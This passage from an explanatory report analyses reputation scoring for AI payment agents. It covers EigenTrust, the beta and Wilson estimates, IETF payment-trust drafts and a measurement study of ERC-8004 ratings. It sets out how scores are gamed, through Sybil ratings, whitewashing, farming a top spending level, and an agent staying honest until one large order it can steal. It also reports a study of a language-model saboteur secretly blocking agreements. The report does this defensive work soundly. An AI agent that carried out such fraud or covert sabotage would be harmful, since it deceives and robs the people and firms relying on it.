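Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the rater's reputation. Under their formula, a single good report counts as half a report if the rater has three good outcomes and no bad ones, and as zero if the rater has no record.

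EigenTrust goes further by calculating everyone's standing together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for networks in which strangers share files:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
2. It divides the results by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. Otherwise an agent could give a friend a million points.
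3. All agents start with equal standing. An agent's new standing is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's standing.
4. The calculation repeats until the standings stop changing.

Suppose three agents have rated one another as follows:

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |

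A and B each receive ratings that total 1.25. Everyone starts with a score of one third, so the first round gives A and B 0.417 each and C 0.167. In the second round, A gets 0.417 × 1 + 0.167 × 0.25 = 0.458, while B gets 0.417 × 0.5 + 0.167 × 0.75 = 0.333. The scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.21 for C. A finishes ahead because most of its rating total comes from B, while most of B's comes from C, which has the lowest score.

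The full method also gives a fixed share of standing in every round to a few agents chosen in advance as trustworthy. This keeps a closed group of agents that praise one another from accumulating all the standing, as long as none of the chosen agents belongs to such a group. In simulations, up to 70 percent of participants acted independently and always sent fake files, while honest participants sent them 5 percent of the time. About 10 percent of downloads were fake.

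A's 0.42 is a relative score, not a 42 percent chance of success. As Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both mediocre. A rating of zero could mean bad experience or no experience. EigenTrust also assumes that agents that provide good service give honest ratings, which may not be true of competitors. It is therefore better suited to weighting the raters than to estimating the risk of one payment. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) combines EigenTrust with the beta method to decide how much each agent's vote counts in reviews of a shared knowledge base.

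### How old evidence fades

If an agent gets worse after a long good run, its old successes can hide the change. Each time a new outcome arrives, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the counts of good and bad outcomes by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, then add the new outcome. The table shows the estimate for the currency agent if its two bad outcomes came first and it now begins to fail every order.

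| New failures in a row | Factor 1 (nothing forgotten) | Factor 0.98 | Factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 87% | 69% |
| 5 | 86% | 82% | 57% |
| 10 | 79% | 71% | 37% |

No single factor gives both a precise score and a quick warning. With a factor of 0.9, the score reacts quickly because it never rests on more than ten outcomes' worth of evidence, but for the same reason even a flawless agent can't score above 11/12, or 92 percent. A score of 99 percent requires a factor of about 0.99, and then five failures in a row lower the score only to 94 percent.

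The firm should therefore have an alarm as well as a score. If an agent normally fails on 4 percent of orders, the chance that three given orders all fail is about one in 15,600. Three failures in a row are a good reason to stop sending money, even if the score is still 89 percent.

A factor that applies once per outcome doesn't change an idle agent's score, so some systems adjust scores based on elapsed time instead. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* moves a score halfway back to 50 percent every 30 days. A score of 94 percent falls to 72 percent after a month without evidence and to 56 percent after three.

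Chard and colleagues run Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn halves the weight of evidence every three days, which is reasonable for a web service that thousands of agents use but too fast for an agent with few customers. An agent that earned one perfect rating a week would never have more than about 1.25 ratings' worth of evidence. Cairn would show at most 29 percent confidence in that agent's score, just below the 30 percent it requires before recommending anything.

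### How to show uncertainty

A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Gatta and colleagues accordingly treat the level of a reputation and the maturity of its record as separate quantities. One remedy is to use a cautious figure in place of the best estimate. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* uses the Wilson lower bound, the bottom of a 95 percent range for the true success rate. For a share *p* of good outcomes among *n*, with *z* = 1.96, it is

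(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Good outcomes | Share | Beta estimate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% | 57% |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 96% | 95% |

The agent with five successes ranks first by share of successes and last by the other two measures. For a $40,000 payment, the firm should use the lower bound, which allows for the currency agent failing more than 13 percent of the time.

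Cairn shows a confidence figure beside each score. The figure is *n* / (*n* + 3), where *n* is the amount of evidence, and Cairn pulls the score towards 50 percent when confidence is low. One very bad rating of a new agent therefore lowers its score only from 50 to 46 percent. An agent without ratings has a score of 50 percent with zero confidence, so a customer can tell it apart from an agent with a long, mediocre record.

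### The payment-trust draft of August 2026

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a score that sets how much an agent may spend. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has not been adopted as a standard. Its sole author's company offers software that implements the proposal. The draft expires on 27 February 2027.

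The score starts with five dimensions, each rated from 0 to 100 and worth 20 percent. An implementer may change the weights, but no dimension may be worth more than 40 percent. The last column gives possible values for the currency agent.

| Dimension | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code attestation | Whether somebody has cryptographically verified the code against its declared specification | 0 |
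| Execution success | Share of transactions without an anomaly, dispute or reversal | 96 |
| Behavioural consistency | How closely amounts, payees and timing follow the agent's usual pattern | 80 |
| Operational tenure | How long the agent has been registered and active | 40 |
| Anomaly history | Higher when anomalies are fewer and milder | 90 |

The average is 61.2. A running bonus, which can't go above 30 or below −30, then moves the score:

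- +0.5 for a successful transaction, or nothing if both agents belong to the same developer
- −2 for an attempt to exceed the spending limit
- −5 for each anomaly, such as a payment over five times the agent's average or more than ten payments in a minute
- −20 for three or more anomalies at once
- −10 for a failed identity check
- −15 for probing, meaning three or more payments within an hour that each exceed 85 percent of the limit

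The agent's 48 successes add 24 points, for a total of 85.2. The score determines its level:

| Level | Score | Limit per transaction | Limit per day | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

The limits apply to whichever agent is paying, so the treasury agent needs L4 to send $40,000 and the currency agent needs it to send the euros. The currency agent qualifies after 51 days with 85.2 points, even though nobody has verified its code. Sharif leaves the five values out of the public response, so the firm wouldn't see the zero. The plain average that Cronian and Johnson use in ERC-8126 has the same weakness.

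The draft also penalises inactivity, by 10 points after 30 days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. The 90-day penalty takes an agent to L0 only if it scored below 50, although Sharif says the penalty "effectively drops to L0". A score of 90 falls to 60, which is L3 and allows payments of $1,000. Some agents would keep L4, because the formula applies the cap of 100 after subtracting the penalty. An agent with an average of 90 and a bonus of 30 has 120 points before the cap, so after 90 idle days it still scores 90. The penalty also disappears as soon as an agent resumes activity, although nothing has shown that the agent still works.

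The penalty for a failed identity check also lets an outsider lower a genuine agent's score. If an outsider impersonates the currency agent and signs the challenge with the wrong key, the check fails and the draft requires a penalty on the genuine agent. One such attempt would lower its score from 85.2 to 75.2 and cut its limit from $50,000 to $1,000.

A successful payment earns half a point whether it was for $1 or $40,000, so an agent can easily build up its score with small payments. An agent that moves from L3 to L4 can also pay $40,000 even if it has never paid more than $1,000. The draft would flag that payment as an anomaly and deduct 5 points, but it doesn't require anyone to block it. Sharif doesn't report any test of whether agents at L4 cause fewer losses than agents at L3.

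*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another early draft by an individual, avoids some of these problems. Hood advises against linear averages, because weak evidence about who the agent is or what code it runs should pull down the whole score. The issuer should publish the separate dimensions, and must sign and date the score. For a payment, Hood recommends a score no more than 30 seconds old. But each issuer chooses its own formula, as credit bureaus do, so scores from two issuers may not be comparable.

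### When the model, prompt, tools or owner changes

Sharif's rule that a new key must not reset the score is sensible, since replacing a key doesn't change how the agent behaves. But the draft has no rule for a new model, prompt or owner, and those changes matter much more.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with its external state and the protocol for interacting with it. By that definition, a new model under an old name is a different agent. However, *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) suggests that a new model that inherits its predecessor's history may pick up the old model's ways of reasoning and using tools.

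Resetting the score after every change would let operators erase a bad agent's failures. An agent with 10 good and 40 bad outcomes has a beta estimate of 21 percent, and its operator could raise this to 50 percent by editing one word of the prompt. A safer rule is to keep all the failures but only a tenth of the successes until the new version has its own record. The currency agent would then have 4.8 good and 2 bad outcomes, and its estimate would fall from 94 to 66 percent.

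This rule also penalises an operator that fixes a security flaw. To soften the penalty, the operator could let an independent tester rerun stored orders with known correct answers on the new version. If the payee and amount are right every time, the scoring service could restore more of the old successes. The checks in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents* include comparison with known answers, the agent's own assessment and another model's judgement. Comparison with known answers is the best of these for payments because an account number is either right or wrong.

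If an agent changes owner, for example when its operator sells its ERC-8004 token, the score should stop counting its earlier successes. The scoring service has to know about this and other changes to the agent, so the record should include a hash of the agent's prompt and tools, the model version and the legal owner's name.

### How a newcomer starts

| System | Starting score |
|---|---|
| Beta method | 50 percent |
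| Cairn | 50 percent, with zero confidence |
| Hood's draft | 40 to 60 percent |
| EigenTrust | 0, apart from the agents chosen in advance |
| Sharif's draft | Not specified |

If scores start at 50 percent, an operator with a lower score can gain by coming back under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity. Starting scores at zero removes that incentive, but if customers always choose the highest score, an honest newcomer never gets a first order. Kamvar and colleagues deal with this by giving participants with a score of zero a 10 percent chance of being chosen.

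In Sharif's draft, the implementer's choice of starting values could determine whether a newcomer can trade. If an agent with no anomalies gets 100 for its anomaly history, that alone earns it 20 points and puts it at L1. If it gets 0 and has no verified code, it starts at L0 with a limit of $0, so it can't make the payments that would raise its score.

A slow start has some value. Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation restrains an operator only if a good name takes long enough to rebuild. Newcomers can start with small orders or have a company with its own record vouch for them. Twenty clean instalments of $2,000 would give the currency agent a beta estimate of 95 percent, but only for orders of that size.

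### One score or a record for each kind of task

*AgentReputation* (2026) argues that an agent's skill at debugging shouldn't count as evidence that it can do security audits. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in seven apps to measure how much it helps to keep a separate record for each app. Giving every task to the agent with the best overall record succeeded on 48.8 percent of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2 percent. The gain is probably a little overstated, because the study used the same results to choose the agents and to score them. On a harder set of tasks, the average score rose by only about one point, compared with four on the original set.

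Separate records help most when agents specialise, but each record then contains less evidence. If only three of the currency agent's 50 conversions were for more than $10,000 and all three succeeded, the Wilson lower bound for large orders is 44 percent.

A scoring service can fill gaps in an agent's record with evidence from related tasks. In Xia and Wang's simulation with one result per skill, borrowing evidence this way reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40 percent. But their formula can dangerously overrate an agent with no direct results in a task. An agent with one perfect result at taking notes and no record at phone tasks gets a perfect estimate for phone tasks, however little weight the borrowed result carries, because the weight cancels out of the fraction. Xia and Wang recommend borrowing only for agents with at least one direct result in the task. Adding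 the beta method's starting counts would also help. At a weight of 0.1, the same agent's estimate for phone tasks would be (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2), or 52 percent.

For the currency agent, the most useful division is by order size. The firm should also keep theft separate from error, because one theft, unlike one late payment, should end the relationship.

### Whether scores predict what agents do next

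In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. The scoring method also detected 95 percent of agents that gave correct answers at first and then only wrong ones. However, these agents were simple, and the method detected them only after they had begun to fail, which would be too late to prevent a single $40,000 theft.

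In the same simulations, the system identified bad agents almost perfectly when customers chose agents at random. When customers refused to deal with agents scoring below a cut-off, detection fell from 1.00 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because the avoided agents received no new ratings. A scoring service should therefore keep sending small test orders to agents that customers avoid.

Language models can use a track record to judge reliability fairly well. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked the most reliable of four peers over 90 percent of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, leading models were right over 85 percent of the time, while two small models were right 40 to 52.5 percent of the time.

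Acting on that knowledge is harder. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Only the scores carried over from one negotiation to the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, and the beta method did so reliably in every condition. But the scores raised the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents had explicit guidance on how to use them. The firm should therefore have ordinary code apply the cut-off instead of relying on the treasury agent to respond sensibly to a score.

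The saboteur had the same goal in every game, so its record predicted its behavior better than the record of an operator waiting to steal one large order would. Agents may also adapt to being scored. In the market experiment in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), reputation made language-model sellers less likely to overcharge or provide too little service. But sellers instructed to value efficiency were more likely to sell customers more than they needed.

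None of these experiments compared payment agents' scores with their later losses. A scoring service with enough customers could do so by checking how many orders have failed since it issued last quarter's scores. If the scores are accurate, agents rated at 94 percent should have failed on about 60 of every 1,000 new orders. The firm should ask for a separate comparison for large orders, since scores that are accurate for $200 purchases could still be badly wrong for a $40,000 conversion.

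## How reputation is faked and how to resist it

A reputation score is informative only if separate customers wrote the ratings and the agent has kept the same name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) describe three ways users undermine these scores: abandoning a bad record and starting over, rating carelessly or dishonestly, and creating fake accounts to supply the ratings. An agent that handles money can also behave honestly until it receives an order valuable enough to steal.

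The fake accounts are called Sybil identities, which means that one party runs them all while pretending to be many. The operator of the earlier agent with 10 good outcomes, 40 bad ones and a beta estimate of 21 percent could open new accounts and report 632 invented successes. This would raise the estimate to 94 percent, the same as the currency agent's. The median fee for posting a rating on the Base blockchain was $0.0027 in early 2026, so the 632 reports would cost about $1.71 there. The operator could also use the accounts to give a competitor bad ratings.

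Separate parties can also produce false ratings by colluding. Two operators might praise each other's agents, or a customer might sell a good review. Checking that every reviewer is a different company doesn't detect this.

An operator can also discard the bad name, which Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call whitewashing.

The hardest attack to detect uses only genuine ratings. The operator fills fifty $10 orders perfectly, waits for a $40,000 order, and keeps the money without filling it. Checking for fake reviewers would reveal nothing wrong before the theft.

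### Three results on cheap identities

Strangers on a network might hope to check for themselves that each account belongs to a different party. In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that in a large network this is practically impossible without a central authority to vouch for identities. A participant in Douceur's model knows the others only through their messages. It can test an account directly, for example by setting a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, or it can accept accounts that others vouch for. Both methods have limits:

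- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass the test under 1,000 names.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, one computer can take them in turn and create as many identities as it likes.
- If five vouchers are enough to admit an account, five attackers can admit any number of fakes. So can a single attacker with the resources of six ordinary participants.
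- If honest participants don't coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest attacker can pose as several parties. With 1,000 honest participants and five vouchers per account, it can have 200 identities.

The authority can be a certificate company, but Douceur also counts the organisations that hand out internet addresses or keys built into hardware. For agents, a company register or a card network could be the authority. A fraudster can still set up several companies, but each one takes time and money and leaves a paper trail.

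In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much free identities hurt honest newcomers. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can keep up almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer.

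Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway, so that starting again costs more than cheating earns. Apart from small losses through mistakes, the average payoff per round is then

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to 0.947 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. As long as names are free, then, some honest newcomers will inevitably be treated badly.

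The alternatives are to charge for names or to limit how many each person can have. An entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will also keep out some honest players with less money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person a single pseudonym per market. It uses a form of signature that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This restores nearly full cooperation without real names, but somebody still has to check that nobody applies twice.

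Dues can also take the form of extra risk. Friedman and Resnick cite a report on online game-card trading, where the trader without a reputation had to send first. Under that convention, an unknown currency agent would deliver its euros before receiving the firm's dollars.

The third result rules out a purely mathematical fix. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric scoring method can resist Sybil identities. Traupman explains that a method is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged. Such a method uses only the pattern of ratings. Suppose a market has ten agents, and an operator creates ten fake accounts that copy every rating, so that fake A rates fake B exactly as A rates B. One of the fakes now has the same record as the best agent in the market, so a symmetric method must give them the same score.

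The firm can avoid this by calculating scores from its own point of view. Suppose it trusts its bank up to 10 points, and the bank trusts the currency agent's operator up to 3. If an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it along such links, the currency agent can't score above 3, even if a thousand fakes praise it. But each fake could also score 3, so the firm should apply that limit to the combined total of everything that depends on the link. EigenTrust departs from symmetry similarly by giving special standing to agents chosen in advance.

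Ethereum's ERC-8107, a draft standard for endorsements between agents, also makes trust depend on which agent is asking. Each agent records which others it vouches for and which it refuses to rely on, and when it makes a decision, its own refusals override other agents' endorsements. But an honest agent with no link to the firm scores zero, and the currency agent probably has no such link.

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, proposes a reputation system with a proved guarantee under extremely pessimistic assumptions. But Christiano also observes that many existing systems are protected only by secret algorithms, by side information about malicious users or by staying away from high stakes, and the last of these protections doesn't apply to a $40,000 payment.

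### ERC-8004's ratings in early 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured how far these attacks had spread in ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry standard. The study covered all 173,473 registrations and every rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
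| Agents with a valid file that names a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

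The second row counts working agents by the study's measure, roughly 12,000 or 7 percent of the total. Even this is generous, because a file can list a service that doesn't do what it promises. Many of the rest are placeholders or copies. One template, for a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", accounts for 49,187 registrations.

The researchers set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and concluded that the registry met none of them:

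- **The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.** ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label. On Base, 764 entries exceeded 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Even ratings with the same label, "review", mixed a five-point scale with a hundred-point one.
- **A few false ratings can't move the score far.** The registry's own summary is a plain mean, which a single extreme number can move anywhere.
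- **Each rating comes from a real transaction.** Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.
- **Faking the score costs more than it can earn.** A rating cost a few cents at most.

On Base, the researchers also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of dollar-token transfer that agent payments normally use there. This test would miss customers who paid by card or by an ordinary transfer, so the true share of paying reviewers could be somewhat higher.

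### How many ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the mean to a target *t*. If the highest possible rating is *v*, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*)

ratings at the maximum, rounded up to a whole number. For an agent with four ratings that average 80 and a target of 90, this gives 4 × 10/10, or four ratings of 100. The total rises from 320 to 720, and 720 divided by eight is 90. Reaching 95 would take twelve.

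The number of fake ratings an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of honest ones, but few agents have many honest ratings. Rated agents had an average of two ratings on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base. Among ratings that used a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

ERC-8004 doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* is always enough to raise the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *t*. In the example above, that rating would be 130. The same formula works for lowering a mean. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

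The researchers compared this cost with the money at stake by adding up the payments each agent on Base had received. The median was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. That figure covers only agents with at least one payment the researchers could trace, and it excludes escrow payments. It also measures what agents had earned so far rather than what a cheat could steal. The firm has much more at stake, since its $40,000 would pay for nearly 15 million ratings on Base.

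### Does shared funding prove common control?

A new blockchain account can't pay fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account, including trails that crossed between blockchains.

Shared funding is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first coins from the same account at a large exchange. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but they describe no exclusion for exchanges' accounts. A platform may also fund its users' accounts to get them started. The researchers found that one account linked to the platform Nookplot had handed out 6,909 agent identities to different addresses.

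The payment records suggest that the method may also have flagged genuine customers who happened to share a funder. On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6 percent of them, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The study treats this as a sign that the proofs are worthless, since a reviewer can write anything in that field. But 669 of these ratings gave a payment reference that matched a real transfer, nearly always into the same escrow contract. These matches could also come from operators who bought from themselves or copied somebody else's reference.

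For some groups the evidence is much stronger. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction. This is very hard to explain without a single script. The main count doesn't treat contracts as funders, so it probably misses groups like this one, as well as any attacker who funds each account separately through an exchange. The count can therefore be too low as well as too high.

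Common control doesn't prove that the ratings are false either. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there, and most of their scores were 70. A company that tests agents automatically might produce such a pattern. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings don't look like simple self-praise. Still, a score that counts one owner's 20 accounts as 20 separate opinions is misleading even if all the ratings are sincere.

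The firm should therefore read the 90.6 percent on Base as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt. That doubt is enough reason to ignore a rating when $40,000 is at stake, but it would be a poor reason to take somebody's deposit.

### The designers' reply

The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 describes its registry as a way to make ratings public in a common format, but it does not promise a trustworthy score. It states that "Sybil attacks are still possible" and expects other companies to build scoring systems on top, for example by deciding which reviewers to trust. The first draft, from August 2025, already said that scoring would probably happen outside the blockchain. According to CryptoSlate, the later text also requires anyone who requests a summary to specify whose ratings to include.

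This is a fair defence of the design. Public records allowed outside researchers to find the suspicious patterns, which would have been hard in a private marketplace. But this doesn't help a firm that needs a score today, because the researchers found that the expected layer of reviewer reputations didn't yet exist. Any company that builds one will have to start from the same ratings, almost none of which refer to a transaction.

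Earlier drafts required an agent to authorise each customer before the customer could leave a rating. This would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but the operator could have authorised its own fake accounts and refused anyone likely to complain. In the version the researchers measured, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can post a rating, and an owner can evade this rule by opening another account.

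### Farming a $50,000 limit in 51 days

Sharif's payment-trust draft is harder to cheat because it counts completed payments and makes agents wait between levels. An attacker can still work out what the top level requires. Sixty successful small payments earn the full 30-point bonus, and the waiting periods add up to 51 days. With the bonus, an average of 50 on the five dimensions gives a score of 80, which qualifies the agent for the $50,000 limit.

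The 60 payments of $1 each total $60. The attacker may get most of that back by paying a second agent it also owns.

Sharif anticipates some of this. The draft denies the bonus for payments between one developer's agents, sets a shared daily limit for those agents, and requires extra auditing at the top level. But the bonus rule and the shared limit work only if the scoring service can identify accounts that belong to the same developer, which is the problem Douceur described.

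The draft's flag for unusually large payments would also miss the theft the firm has most reason to fear. A dishonest currency agent would receive the firm's $40,000 and then pay nothing out, and the flag only checks payments the agent makes.

According to the draft, a patient adversary who trades legitimately for 60 days or more can reach the top level, but running an honest business for that long may cost more than the fraud brings in. That seems unlikely for an automated service. If hosting and supervision cost $100 a day, 60 days come to $6,000, and one stolen order brings in $40,000. The attacker can also prepare ten agents under different names during the same 51 days.

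To deter theft, the wait would have to cost an operator at least as much profit as it could steal. Suppose an honest operator makes a profit of $400 on each of 250 orders a year, or $100,000 in total. If it steals $40,000 and starts again under a new name, it loses at most 51 days of profit, about $14,000, and comes out $26,000 ahead. The wait would have to last 146 days to make this theft unprofitable. If the operator could steal $40,000 from each of five customers on the same day, the wait would have to last two years. Few honest newcomers could survive that long, which is the social cost that Friedman and Resnick describe.

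### How well the proposed defences work

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several changes to ERC-8004, each of which would stop some of the attacks above. The researchers haven't built or tested these changes.

Replacing the mean with a median protects against a single absurd rating. An attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control a median, so one rating of −155,000 would have made almost no difference to the agent with 1,552 ratings. A median does little to protect agents with only a few ratings. If an agent's four ratings are 70, 80, 80 and 90, four more ratings of 100 raise the median from 80 to 95, while the mean rises only to 90. If most ratings in a market are fake, the median will be a fake rating. Medians are also unsuitable for recording plain success and failure, because an agent that fails on 40 percent of its orders still has a median outcome of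 "success". For payment outcomes, it is better to allow only values from 0 to 1 and keep the mean.

Proof of payment would help only if the registry's software confirmed that the reviewer had paid the agent before it posted the rating. That would stop strangers from posting ratings for free, but an operator could still pay itself. It could send the same $40,000 back and forth between two of its own accounts 48 times and build a record of 48 large conversions for little more than the transaction fees. Faking this proof becomes expensive when someone else keeps part of each payment. If an independent escrow service kept 1 percent, each fake $40,000 conversion would cost $400, or $19,200 for all 48. But honest customers would also pay the 1 percent, and a thief expecting to steal from several firms might still think the $19,200 was worth spending.

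A cap on each reviewer's influence addresses cases like the one on Base, where a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. It would have had no effect on the group of 80 accounts, which each rated each of its ten agents only once. The researchers therefore want the cap to apply to the person or company behind the accounts, which requires a way to identify them.

Another proposal is to make ratings cost more as the stakes rise. If a firm would hand over $40,000 on the strength of four ratings, each would have to cost at least $10,000 to make the attack unprofitable. No honest customer would pay that to leave a review. A refundable deposit is more realistic, but somebody has to decide which ratings were dishonest. A participant in Ethereum's developer forum argued that a light bond for ERC-8004 gives too little security for most uses without verification and a way to settle disputes.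 Weighting ratings by the amount paid avoids the need for a deposit, but it only works if the payments carry a fee the operator can't recover.

Filters for linked reviewers would already remove many low-effort fake reviews, because many attackers don't hide their funding. They will start hiding it once such filters are in general use. An attacker who funds each account with a separate withdrawal from a large exchange looks like any other customer of that exchange, so the filter must either let the fakes through or treat all of the exchange's customers as one person. Counting a linked group as a single reviewer, instead of deleting its ratings, limits the harm to honest users when the filter is wrong.

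Credentials that tie each reviewer to a registered company are harder to get around. The once-only pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick propose could serve the same purpose without publishing customers' names. Neither would stop two real companies from colluding, or an operator with a genuine record from stealing the next large order.

The firm can apply the strictest of these filters to the currency agent by hand, counting only conversions for which it can identify the customer and confirm the payment. If none of the 48 successes meets that test, the firm should treat the agent as a newcomer, whatever its profile shows. The firm could then ask the operator to name three companies that have each converted about $40,000 through the agent, and call them on numbers listed in an official register. This might take an hour, and arranging three convincing false references would cost the operator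 far more than $1.71.

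## Matching the amount of checking to what is at stake

Spending an hour calling references makes sense before a $40,000 conversion but not before a $10 one. To decide how much checking a deal needs, the firm has to work out how much it could lose, which may be more or less than the price.

| What to measure | Question | In the currency purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much money leaves before anything comes back? | $40,000 |
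| Reversibility | Could anyone undo the payment? | No, if the firm pays from a blockchain account |
| Harm to others | Who else suffers if the deal fails? | The supplier, who is waiting for the euros |
| Access | What else can the agent reach? | Nothing, if it receives only the money |
| Total exposure | How much is at risk in all the open deals that could fail for the same reason? | $120,000, if two sister companies use the same agent that day |

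Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and the severity of a failure among the things to weigh before giving a task to an agent. They recommend stricter limits for a trade than for a draft email, because a firm can discard the draft but can't take back a completed trade. If a bank recovers half of all misdirected payments, the average loss on a misdirected $40,000 payment drops to $20,000, but the firm must still be able to survive losing the full amount.

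An agent's access can matter far more than its price. Suppose the firm pays an agent $20 to sort invoices and gives it the login to an account that holds $300,000. The value at risk is $300,000, and the agent can also read every supplier's bank details. Because the suppliers have no influence over how carefully the firm checks the agent, the firm should count their possible losses along with its own, even if no court would make it pay for them.

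Total exposure is easy to miss because each check covers only one deal. If the firm and its two sister companies each approve $40,000 on the same afternoon, a dishonest operator can take $120,000.

### The expected-loss rule

For each set of checks it could run, the firm adds the cost of the checks to the loss it should still expect afterwards. It then picks the set with the lowest total:

total = *C* + *p* × *V*

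*C* is the cost of the checks, *p* is the chance of loss after them, and *V* is the value at risk. The costs and probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each row includes the checks in the rows above it, and bold marks the lowest total for each amount.

| Checks | Cost | Remaining chance of loss | Total for $50 | Total for $218 | Total for $40,000 | Total for $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
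| None | $0 | 2% | **$1.00** | $4.36 | $800 | $40,000 |
| Identity and reputation | $1 | 1% | $1.50 | **$3.18** | $401 | $20,001 |
| Attestation | $5 | 0.4% | $5.20 | $5.87 | **$165** | $8,005 |
| Audit | $3,000 | 0.1% | $3,000.05 | $3,000.22 | $3,040 | **$5,000** |

The best choice changes where two neighbouring rows have the same total. If the cheaper set costs *C*₁ and leaves a risk of *p*₁, and the dearer one costs *C*₂ and leaves *p*₂, this happens at

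*V* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Identity and reputation checks are worth their cost for transactions above $1/0.01, or $100. The threshold for attestation is $4/0.006, or about $667, and the threshold for an audit is $2,995/0.003, or about $998,000. Attestation is therefore worth its cost for the $40,000 conversion, but an audit is not.

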